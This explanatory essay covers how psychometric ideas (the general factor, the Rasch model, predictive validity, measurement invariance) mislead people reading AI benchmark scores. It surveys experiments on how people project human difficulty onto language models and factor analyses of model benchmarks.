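# Why intuitions from testing people mislead when reading AI evaluation scores

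## What a test score tells us about a person, and why

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do by setting it tasks and marking the results. Many evaluations resemble a school exam. They use a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers call a benchmark, and report a percentage. Some use a real exam written for people. The learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the resulting headlines, such as ChatGPT passing every high school test or beating students on law school tests.

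Suppose a law student and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, like the one behind ChatGPT) take the same contract-law exam and both score 80%. An employer can guess a good deal about the student that the exam didn't test. She can probably still answer the questions from her introductory course. She would score close to 80% on a similar exam next week, and rewording one question would not change her score much. She can most likely add up an invoice. None of these guesses follows from the model's 80%. Some may well be true of the model, but somebody has to check, because the guesses about the student rely on facts about people.

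Those facts come from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits with tests, which researchers developed by studying people and intended for testing them. Five of those facts explain most of what a test score tells us about a person.

### Why a short test can stand for much more

People who do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared boys at a preparatory school on classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two close pitches apart. All fifteen correlations between pairs of these six measures were positive. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.) The highest was .83, between classics and French. The lowest was .40, between musical talent and pitch discrimination, though one might have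 expected these to be closely related. Musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics, at .51.

Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and the general factor is the single statistical dimension that summarises it. The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given cognitive test. Spearman's main correlation at this school rests on only 22 boys, but later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern. Its cause is less settled. Spearman attributed it to one common mental function, while Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise with no general ability at all, provided that each test draws on several of many small abilities and different tests share some of them. Whatever the cause, as long as the correlations hold, a good mark in one subject is some evidence that a person will do well in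 the others.

However, ability in one area is only some evidence of ability in another. Spearman pointed out that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually, and that a correlation allows for such cases and can even be used to predict how many there will be. He also knew of smaller correlations among students at Columbia University, which he attributed to specialisation, since by that age each student has picked the subjects that serve his purpose and neglects the rest. So even among people, how well one ability predicts another depends on who is in the group and how they have spent their time.

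Questions, too, have a fairly stable order of difficulty. Test-makers find it, Roschelle explains, by writing a large bank of questions, trying them out on a sample of students, and keeping only the ones that separate stronger students from weaker ones. The order reflects how people learn. Somebody who can integrate a function can nearly always add two fractions, because they learned fractions years earlier and have used them ever since.

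A test also gives every candidate the same time and instructions, so differences in marks come from the candidates rather than the testing conditions. Marks are consistent from one examination to another. In Spearman's school, one examination paper correlated with another in the same subject at .86 on average, and one whole examination with another at .95. He found examination marks far more consistent than teachers' impressions of who was bright.

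The whole method depends on keeping the questions secret. A forty-word vocabulary test can represent a vocabulary of thousands only if the candidate doesn't know which forty words will be on it. If the list leaks, a candidate can get a perfect score by memorising it in an evening. The limits of human memory give test-makers some protection, since hardly anyone could memorise a bank of several thousand questions, even with a copy of it.

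Researchers have also compared test scores with what people do outside the test. Spearman mentioned the common complaint that high marks in Greek syntax are no guide to a man's capacity to command troops, and replied that one should measure how good a guide they are. The United States Employment Service later made such comparisons in over 700 studies of a single set of tests, the General Aptitude Test Battery. The results, described below, are less favorable to tests than one might expect.

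### The Rasch model, and why an easy mistake damns a person

Item response theory is a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the item (an item being one question or task). Its simplest member is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks*, who fit models of this family to AI systems, give an equation of the same form:

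P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. Each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The zero point is a convention, and here it can stand for a candidate of average ability and a question of average difficulty.

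| | Easy item (−2) | Middling item (0) | Hard item (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak candidate (−2) | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Middling candidate (0) | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Strong candidate (+2) | 98% | 88% | 50% |

With a gap of four points, a strong candidate has a 98.2% chance of solving an easy item and a 1.8% chance of failing it. The weak candidate fails the same item half the time, so failure is about 28 times as likely from the weak candidate as from the strong one (50 divided by 1.8). If an examiner knows he is facing one of these two and thinks the odds are nine to one that it is the strong one, this single mistake should change his estimate to about three to one that it is the weak one.

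The informative results are a hard item solved and an easy item failed. Each shifts the odds by a factor of 28, the first toward the candidate being strong and the second toward the candidate being weak. A missed hard item shifts the odds by a factor of only two, because the strong candidate misses it half the time and the weak one nearly always. A correct answer on an easy item also shifts them by a factor of only two.

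If a person gets exactly one of the two items right, the odds under the Rasch model that it was the easy one are exp(4) to 1, or about 55 to 1. Ability cancels out of this calculation, so the odds are the same for weak and strong candidates. Solving the hard item and missing the easy one is therefore rare at every level of ability, and an examiner who sees it is right to suspect a careless slip, a misread question or copying.

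The figure of 28 depends on the Rasch model, which is a severe simplification. It ignores carelessness and lucky guesses, and it assumes that every item is equally good at distinguishing strong candidates from weak ones. Zhou and colleagues use a fuller model that gives each item its own guessing rate, its own power to discriminate and a ceiling, which is the best success rate that even a very able test-taker reaches. Suppose the ceiling on the easy item is 95%, because anyone might slip one time in twenty. The strong candidate now fails it about 6.7% of the time and the weak one 52.5%, so the ratio drops from 28 to 8. One wrong answer is still strong evidence that a candidate is weak, but a small allowance for slips has made that evidence much less strong, and the allowance that suits people may not suit other test-takers.

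Every version of the equation gives an item a single difficulty for everyone who takes the test. This is a decent approximation for people of similar schooling. For a language model, it assumes that the items people find harder are also harder for the model. Human difficulty and model difficulty have to count as separate quantities until someone has compared them. Experiments suggest that people tend to skip this comparison and expect items to have the same order of difficulty for models as for humans.

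### How well human scores predict work

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts an outcome outside the test. Psychologists who study hiring usually express it as a correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance. For more than two decades, the standard figure for tests of general cognitive ability was .51, from Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) challenged that figure in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

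The .51 figure starts from a raw correlation of .28, found in studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery in jobs of medium complexity. Two corrections raise it to .51. The first is for noise in supervisors' ratings, which makes any real relationship with the test look weaker. Hunter assumed the ratings had a reliability of .60, and dividing .28 by the square root of .60 gives .36. Sackett and colleagues accept this correction.

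Sackett and colleagues dispute the correction for range restriction. If an employer hires only high scorers, a study of the employees covers a narrow range of scores, which shrinks the correlation. (Height explains little about who plays well in a professional basketball team, where everybody is tall.) Hunter's adjustment for this raised .36 by 42%, to .51. But the employers in these studies had not used the scores to hire anybody, so the range could have narrowed only to the extent that the test agreed with whatever method they did use. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the test and the hiring method correlate at .50 or less, and the employer hires more than one applicant in ten, the spread of scores among employees is at least 90% of the spread among applicants. An adjustment as large as Hunter's would require a correlation of .80 or more, which they find implausible. They dropped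 the adjustment, pooled the American studies with European ones and arrived at .31.

The same mistake had inflated the figures for other hiring methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side and reports how much validity varies between settings. The last column below gives the validity that about nine in ten settings exceed.

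| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

Suppose two applicants are picked at random, and that scores and job performance both follow a bell curve. With a validity of .31, the applicant with the higher score is the better worker about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the old figure of .51, it would be 67%. Even the structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, reaches only 64%, and Sackett and colleagues suggest treating its validity as .42 plus or minus .24.

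The correlation between cognitive ability and job performance is even lower in newer data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and reports a raw correlation of .16 and a corrected one of .22. One proposed explanation is that manufacturing jobs dominated the old studies, while performance in a modern job includes more teamwork and dealing with people, which reasoning tests predict less well.

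Oh, Le and Roth dispute the revision, arguing that range restriction can matter even where employers did not hire on the test. Sackett and colleagues reply that it can if the hiring method correlated with the test above .70 and the employer hired one applicant in ten or fewer, but that the typical study is far from meeting these conditions. Their reply seems fair, though it rests on a judgement about past hiring practices, which most of the studies did not record. They also maintain that testing is still useful. Across all the combinations of five common methods that they tried, average validity fell only from .51 to .47 under the new estimates. Cognitive ability also remains, on current knowledge, the best predictor of how people do in long and expensive training, although nobody has yet rechecked that result for the same error.

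Human tests are imperfect too, so it would be unfair to expect an AI benchmark to predict better than any exam for people does. A person's result on one exam paper is a good guide to their result on another in the same subject, and success on a hard question is a good guide to success on an easier one of the same kind. General tests predict job performance only weakly. Sackett and colleagues find that measures close to the job, such as knowledge tests written for it, tend to predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. Still, employers know roughly how weak the prediction is, because psychologists spent decades comparing test scores with ratings of job performance. For a new kind of test-taker, researchers have to build that knowledge from scratch.

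### When equal scores mean different things

A score can also mislead when the test works differently for different groups. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in each, so that equal scores mean the same thing in both.

A maths test made up mostly of word problems in English also tests English when some pupils only half know the language. One such pupil, with a maths ability of +2, would normally have a 98% chance of solving an easy problem of difficulty −2. If the wording adds three points of difficulty for her, the problem's difficulty becomes +1 and her chance falls to 73%, the same as for a native speaker of ability −1. She has no such disadvantage on the test's page of bare equations. Because her total depends on her English as well as her maths, she is better at maths than a native speaker who gets the same total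 without any trouble with the wording. She will also miss simple word problems while solving hard equations, so a teacher who doesn't know about her difficulty with English will call her erratic.

Test-makers look for this kind of failure by comparing, item by item, people of similar overall ability from different groups, but those groups have all been human. Roschelle points out that exam items are calibrated on samples of human students, which offers no guarantee about other kinds of test-taker. He thinks ChatGPT is less like a physicist than like a housepainter he once sat next to on a flight, who had taught himself physics from encyclopedias and whose knowledge was broad but shallow. That judgement needs its own evidence and may be true of some models but not others. The calibration problem would remain even if a model were far better than any physicist, because we still couldn't tell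 from human calibration what its score meant. Researchers disagree about whether recalibrating the tests on models would solve this or whether they need a different theory of measurement.

### How an AI evaluation runs, and two ways to misread it

An AI evaluation, like an exam, starts with a set of items. Zhou and colleagues used eleven well-known benchmarks, ranging in size from 164 programming problems to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The evaluators put each item in a prompt, the text that the model receives, which may include instructions or worked examples. A harness, the software around the model during a test, delivers the prompt and determines which tools the model can use, how it handles memory and how many attempts it gets. The model usually generates its answer by sampling, which means drawing each next fragment of text at random from the options it rates as likely, so the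 same question can get a different answer on a second run. Depending on the benchmark, a program then compares the answer with a key or runs the model's code to see whether it works, or a second language model judges the answer. The published percentage is the share of items marked correct under these conditions. Changing the harness changes test conditions that an invigilator would keep the same for every human candidate.

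A reader who applies human expectations to such a percentage can go wrong in two ways. One is misplaced surprise at a result that is unusual for a person but ordinary for a model. When a model solves a difficult algebra problem and then miscounts the letters in a word, the reader reacts as if the Rasch model's 55-to-1 event had happened. Some conclude that the algebra must have been a trick. But those odds assume an order of difficulty that may not hold for the model, and if it doesn't, the miscount is little evidence about the algebra either way.

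Misplaced reassurance is confidence drawn from a score that does not support it. A hospital may see a model's high mark on a medical licensing exam and assume that the model can also manage the simpler parts of a doctor's day, as any human who had earned the mark could. A low score can also give false reassurance about safety when developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. If a human applicant failed the elementary questions on such a test, nobody would worry about the advanced ones. But a model may fail the elementary questions because the prompt was clumsy, or because the harness lacked a tool or cut the model off after one attempt, and the same model may succeed when someone else uses it. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance elicitation, and a low score from a test with little elicitation is weak evidence that the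 model is harmless.

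## Experiments on how people predict an AI system from a few answers

Both misreadings depend on people judging an AI system's answers much as they would judge a person's. Since 2023, several research groups have tested whether people do this by showing them a few of a system's answers, or only its scores, and asking how the system will do on something else.

The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the habit human projection: predicting an AI system's performance from features, such as human difficulty, that predict human performance. In their model, a person who projects assumes that the system has a single level of ability, so easy failures and hard successes count most, as in the Rasch model. The person also has to decide which tasks are easy for the AI, and fills the gap with what they know about people:

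perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

λ ranges from 0, where the person judges the AI without considering what people find difficult, to 1, where they assume that exactly the same things are difficult for the AI.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics

To test whether people project human difficulty onto an AI, Dreyfuss and Raux needed questions whose difficulty for people doesn't predict how an AI will do. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schoolchildren, and paid adults online to answer them. They measured each question's human difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92%. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) then answered each question once, getting 82% right, compared with 67% for the people. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong whether people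 found them trivial or very hard. Many of the questions had never been available online, which makes memorised answers a less likely explanation.

The best forecast for such a system is about 82% on every question. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's answers and another 222 to forecast those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant solved ten questions, gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the person had answered each one correctly, and could earn a few cents for accuracy. Participants didn't see the difficulty figures, and neither group knew about the other.

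Participants' forecasts fell as questions got harder for people, by almost seven points for every ten points of difficulty when they were predicting a person and by about three when they were predicting ChatGPT. They expected ChatGPT to answer around 90% of the easiest questions correctly and 65% of the hardest, but its actual accuracy was near 80% on both. Their average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. Human intuition would therefore have worked well for guessing ChatGPT's total score, but anyone using it to decide which questions to give ChatGPT would have trusted the model too much on the easy ones and too little on the hard ones.

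Difficulty mattered only half as much for ChatGPT, perhaps because people only partly project human difficulty onto it, or perhaps because they project it fully but picture ChatGPT as a very strong student who would find few school questions hard. Dreyfuss and Raux found that, among participants judging a person, the most optimistic tenth had nearly the same slope as participants judging ChatGPT. This favours the strong-student explanation, but only weakly, because people who give high forecasts for everything tend to have a flat slope anyway.

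In the next part of the experiment, participants forecast how a test-taker would do on one of the hardest questions, saw how the same test-taker had done on a different question, and then revised the forecast. The regression estimates imply that a success on a hard question raised forecasts for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For human test-takers, the gaps were about 16 and 11 points. Raux, in an interview in Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, describes the result as overreaction to both hard successes and easy mistakes. This is correct, though for ChatGPT the overreaction to easy mistakes was much smaller. That may be partly because the question being forecast was also hard, so a success on a hard question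 was more similar to it than a mistake on an easy one.

### What projection costs

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who projects fully will never settle on giving one kind of task, easy or hard, to people and the other to an AI, even when that division is best. For example, in their experiment people solved 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. No single ability value in the Rasch equation gives 66% on both. If the manager sees equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the closest fit predicts that the AI will solve about 90% of the easy ones and 42% of the hard ones. Both figures are higher than the human rates, so the manager gives the AI everything, including the easy tasks that people do better.

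The proof assumes that the manager keeps believing in a single ability, however badly that belief fits the evidence. To see whether real people do, Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment with 60 rounds. In each round, participants saw a task, coloured to show whether it was easy or hard, gave it to a person or to the AI, and learned whether their pick had succeeded. Afterwards they chose who would do a final ten tasks of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. For the other 58, it was a "black box", which the instructions described without referring to humans. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the plainer presentation to weaken projection.

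In the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI every task, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard tasks, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did. On average, this division gets 14.4 of the final 20 tasks right, giving the AI everything gets 13.2, and using only people gets 10.1. Trusting the AI with everything therefore gets about one fewer task right than the best division, while refusing to use it gets more than four fewer. That more than half of the Morgan group still chose well after seeing 60 results suggests that many people will drop the single-ability assumption when they keep seeing evidence against it.

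The evidence that the black box improved people's choices is weaker than the evidence that it reduced full adoption. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, it also reduced full adoption but did not increase how often people made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that those participants had misjudged which colour people found hard, so for the second sample they labelled the tasks as "grade school" and "high school" level. The misjudgement could plausibly explain why choices did not improve in the first sample, but the evidence for improvement then comes only from the 117 people in the second, and chance alone would produce a difference that large almost one time in twenty. The black box also made people expect less of the AI in general, which would reduce full adoption by itself, although the reduction remained after statistically controlling for those expectations.

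Projection can also make people give up on a useful system. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, answers each question with the closest match from a set of staff-checked answers. When the match is wrong, the user gets sound advice about something else. Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs in which users had asked the same thing in different words and received answers that other parents rated equally useless. The two answers differed in how understandable the mistake was. For example, when users asked for the best brand of car seat, one answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and another discussed brands of baby food.

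The 905 participants, all parents or prospective parents, saw three useful answers from a chatbot and then two useless ones. For some participants the useless answers were understandable mistakes, and for others they were strange ones. Confidence in the chatbot fell 80% more among those who saw the strange mistakes. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 49% chose the chatbot after understandable mistakes and 39% after strange ones. Over the following three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot. These are only about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on the choice of link.

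Dreyfuss and Raux seem to go too far in treating the two kinds of mistake as equally uninformative because Dewey always gives the answer that its own measure of similarity ranks highest. A matching system that confuses car seats with baby food may well be worse at matching in general, even if most of its answers are useful, as Dewey's are. They have shown that people respond to how human a mistake looks as well as to how much the answer helped. Zaino reports Raux's suggestion that developers might train models to give more weight to the mistakes that most damage trust. But if training removed only the mistakes that look strange to people, trust could rise more than competence.

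### The human generalization function

Choosing what to use a model for is also the starting point for Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. In ordinary use people pick the questions, and they tend to pick ones they believe the model can answer. Vafa and colleagues write b(x | x′, f) for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, once the person has seen its response to another question, x′. They call b the human generalization function. These beliefs determine h(x | f), the share of use that people give to each question, and the model's performance in use is

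Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over all questions. In a benchmark, the shares are fixed in advance. Here they depend on the model, and a better model can therefore do worse.

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the weaker model sees its limits, gives it only arithmetic and never gets a wrong answer. A user who sees the stronger model solve multivariable problems concludes that it can do mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If these come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong. But it also solves the multivariable problems, which the weaker model can't, so whether the user is worse off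 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models if one is at least as good as the other on every question and neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows only that some pattern of use would produce the reversal. To test whether people's actual beliefs do so, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Fifty-seven of the tasks were subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in fields from law to mathematics, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

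In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate for one question after seeing an answer to the other. This was reasonable, since an answer about a television sitcom is no guide to arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. The 18,972 judgements so overstate how often a single answer changes people's estimates.

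When people did revise their beliefs, they did so predictably. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's answer had been correct. It estimated that wrong answers change minds more often than right ones (46% of the time versus 32%). Some of its predictions resemble the results with school mathematics. For example, it predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colours would hardly change people's expectations for a difficult chemistry question, whereas a wrong answer would lower them. Vafa and colleagues warn that such patterns do not hold everywhere.

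They also found cases where correct answers made people too confident in a model. People who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do a short sum with single-digit numbers, but it got the sum wrong. Others saw it correctly track players swapping positions in a football match, but it failed on an almost identical puzzle about another player in the same team.

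Vafa and colleagues measured how well people's beliefs fit the models by comparing the beliefs that BERT predicted with the actual answers of eight models. A score of 1 would mean that people were certain the model would be right wherever it was, and expected every wrong answer. Each column below represents a user who relies on the model only when they are at least as confident as the level shown, so mistakes count for more in the columns further right.

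| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | .466 | .397 | .393 | .392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | .512 | .393 | .384 | .381 |
| GPT-3.5 | .528 | .397 | .386 | .382 |
| GPT-4 | .569 | .408 | .386 | .379 |

At 50%, GPT-4 has the best score of the eight models, but at 99% it has the worst. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

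The table supports a narrower but still troubling claim, that people seem no better at foreseeing a strong model's mistakes than a weak one's. GPT-4 still leads at the 90% threshold, and at 99% it trails Alpaca, a far weaker model, by only .013, in a comparison that uses 500 sampled pairs of questions and estimated beliefs. The scoring also divides by each model's own weighted total of right and wrong answers, so at 99% GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. If people acted on 60% of any model's wrong answers, they would take 12 wrong answers from a model that errs on 20 questions in a hundred and 36 from one that errs on 60, yet the two models would score almost the same at that threshold. The 99% scores do mean that, on average, people would give a chance of around 60% that the model is right on questions it gets wrong, and this is about as true of GPT-4 as of Alpaca.

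It would help to know how well people do at the same task with human test-takers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory study of a related mistake, cites Vafa and colleagues as finding that people generalise well from one human answer to another but poorly for language models. However, the main results from Vafa and colleagues cover only language models.

### Expecting one ability where there are several

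A published score summarises many answers, so an experiment that gave people scores comes closer to how they read benchmarks. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer sixteen sets of twelve trivia questions, covering art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The AI was actually several language models, chosen for each topic to do about as well as the human partners, so it had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person.

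Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of twelve, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw scores corrected their estimates over the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. After all sixteen sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues studied how participants imagined their partner's abilities by applying item response theory to the participants' estimates instead of to test answers. Their model gave each partner a separate perceived ability in each of the four topics and estimated how strongly these abilities were correlated. It predicted later estimates better than a model with a single ability, so participants had noticed some strengths and weaknesses. But they expected the AI's abilities to be much more highly correlated than a person's,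 even after seeing scores that contradicted this. When a weak AI did worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates in every topic, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low.

In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, one answer rarely changed people's expectations about an unrelated question. The difference is probably due to the amount of evidence. One answer about art history is weak evidence, while a score of four out of twelve gives an impression of the system as a whole. If so, people will be more tempted to generalise across subjects from benchmark scores than from single answers.

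People also do not treat an AI simply as another human. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set of questions lowered their estimate for their human partner too, but hardly changed their estimate for the AI. In school mathematics, difficulty lowered forecasts for ChatGPT only half as much as forecasts for a person. People seem to imagine something like an exceptionally able and consistent student. A patchwork built to resemble human partners cannot show whether real models are as uneven as people, or more so.

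### Newer studies and expert judges

The models in these experiments are old. Kelly and colleagues collected their data in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, and GPT-4 was the strongest model that Vafa and colleagues examined. The models' age matters less for the finding that people project than for how much projecting misleads them, because that depends on how a particular model's errors are distributed. But people may have changed too, since many more of them now use these systems.

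A later experiment suggests that part of the pattern persists. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of eight successes and failures. They told some participants that the sequences were stock-market predictions by an AI model, others that they were predictions by a human forecaster, and others that they came from dice. Participants then decided whether to count on a success next time. Past successes influenced them most when the source was human, less when it was AI, and least when it was dice. After a streak, participants treated AI and human forecasters alike, but with dice they tended to expect the streak to break. The experiment did not test the projection of difficulty, because nothing in the sequences was easy or hard.

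*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes two ways of being wrong about an AI's capability, over-perception and under-perception, and raises the question of whether repeated use would correct them. The experimental results are mixed. After sixty rounds of feedback, most people could divide two kinds of task correctly, but people's beliefs about four topics were still far from accurate after sixteen sets of trivia. A capability profile is presumably harder to learn the more parts it has, and a general-purpose model's profile has a great many.

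The participants were mostly online workers paid small sums, and experts might do better. The evidence on experts is indirect. Dreyfuss and Raux cite management consultants whose work got worse with GPT-4 when they misjudged what it could do, and radiologists who became no more accurate with the help of good AI predictions because they gave them the wrong weight. Projection need not have caused either misjudgment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a language model's responses match people's in the situations tested, scientists who use models in place of human participants can be led to expect a match in related situations too. The paper does not test this experimentally, but the inference is the same one, made by people whose profession is measuring behaviour.

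None of these experiments gave people a published benchmark result and asked what else the model could do. They used single answers and twelve-question scores, so applying their findings to a table of benchmark percentages is an extrapolation. A percentage also doesn't show which items the model failed, so readers of benchmarks will see few easy failures to overreact to. Nothing in the percentage will correct the expectation that a good score on hard questions guarantees right answers on easy ones.

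### When projection is a reasonable default

People have to start somewhere. Rambachan, in MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, puts the habit down to the fact that language models "often seem so human". Dreyfuss and Raux add that someone with little experience of AI has little else to go on, and they show that λ can come out of perfectly rational reasoning. Let the person begin with the guess that a task is as difficult for the AI as for people, with an uncertainty of σ_H. They then get some evidence of the AI's real difficulty, with a typical error of σ_s. The best way to combine the two gives

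λ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_H²)

If the evidence is twice as uncertain as the initial guess, λ is 0.8, and the person should rely mostly on human difficulty. As evidence accumulates, σ_s shrinks and λ should fall.

Projection works well only when an AI system tends to fail on the tasks people find hard. On school mathematics, human difficulty did not predict ChatGPT 3.5's failures, and a user who projected would have forecast better by ignoring it. When a model's failures do follow human difficulty, projection gives a quick and mostly accurate forecast from a handful of answers. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore decline to call projection a bias. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the distortion, but would learn more slowly and might put off using a helpful system.

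This defence works best for a parent trying a chatbot for the first time. It is much weaker for a hospital or government department choosing a model, because an organisation like that has the resources to test the model on the tasks it plans to use it for.

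## Correlations between benchmarks, and uneven ability within one model

The trivia players in the study by Kelly and colleagues expected an AI's abilities to correlate more closely than a person's. Across models, they do. A language model that beats its rivals at algebra will usually beat them at history too, with fewer exceptions than among people. Yet a model often has a jagged profile compared with a person. Its pattern of strengths and weaknesses would be very unusual in one human. Both findings can be true because the correlations come from comparing models with each other, while the unevenness appears only when a model's scores are compared with human ones.

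### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying dimensions that account for the correlations among many tests. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst standardises each column by subtracting the benchmark's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Each entry then shows only how a model compares with the other models, because the benchmark's average has been removed. Next, the analyst correlates every pair of columns. In principal component analysis, the simplest version, the analyst finds the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most from model to model. If all the correlations are positive, all the weights are too, and this sum is the general factor.

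Researchers usually report how much of the total variation (the variance) the general factor accounts for. When k tests all correlate with one another at r, the figure is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If twelve tests all correlate at .50, the first factor explains 54% of the variance. With five such tests it explains 60%, although nothing about the test-takers has changed, and with five unrelated tests it still explains 20%. Comparing these shares across different sets of tests is therefore risky, and the average correlation is safer to compare. Some methods also exclude the variation specific to each test, which lowers the share. To decide how many factors to keep, analysts scramble the data many times and keep only the factors that are larger than chance alone would produce.

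### The evidence for a general factor in models

For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac collected models' scores on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, history, health and common sense. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of .73. For people, the average correlation across a wide range of ability tests is between .45 and .50. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one test also beats it on a second test about 76% of the time, compared with about 66% for people.

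Part of this difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, and models don't get tired, so the scores contain little noise to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was .63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, so a closer human comparison is the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test, which correlate with one another at .55 to .60. Together, these two comparisons leave little of the difference unexplained, though Ilić and Gignac, who make them separately, conclude that neither fully explains it.

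Other researchers have found a dominant factor in different kinds of data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed published scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, built a dataset called WILD by running every model on every task with the same software. They left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered scores for major models released from 2019 to 2025, mostly from developers' own reports. The average correlation between his eight benchmarks was .82, though the correlations for some pairs may be based on as few as five models.

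| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Krakauer's 90% is less impressive than it looks because he used only five tests. The WILD figure is probably the most informative, since it covers models from 26 organisations and far more kinds of task. In that dataset, up to two further factors were larger than chance would produce, so the general factor is dominant but may not be the only one.

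### How three lopsided models can correlate almost perfectly

Suppose three models take a vocabulary test and a map-reading test. Their scores are (90, 10), (95, 20) and (99, 30), with vocabulary first. The model with the best vocabulary is also the best at reading maps, and the correlation between the two tests is .998. A principal component analysis would find a general factor that explains 99.9% of the variance. Yet every model answers nearly all the vocabulary questions correctly and gets most of the map questions wrong.

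Standardising removes this gap before the analyst calculates any correlations. The best model's standardised scores are 1.2 for vocabulary and 1.2 for maps, and the middle model's are 0.1 and 0.0. Both models' abilities now look even because standardising subtracted the three models' low average on maps.

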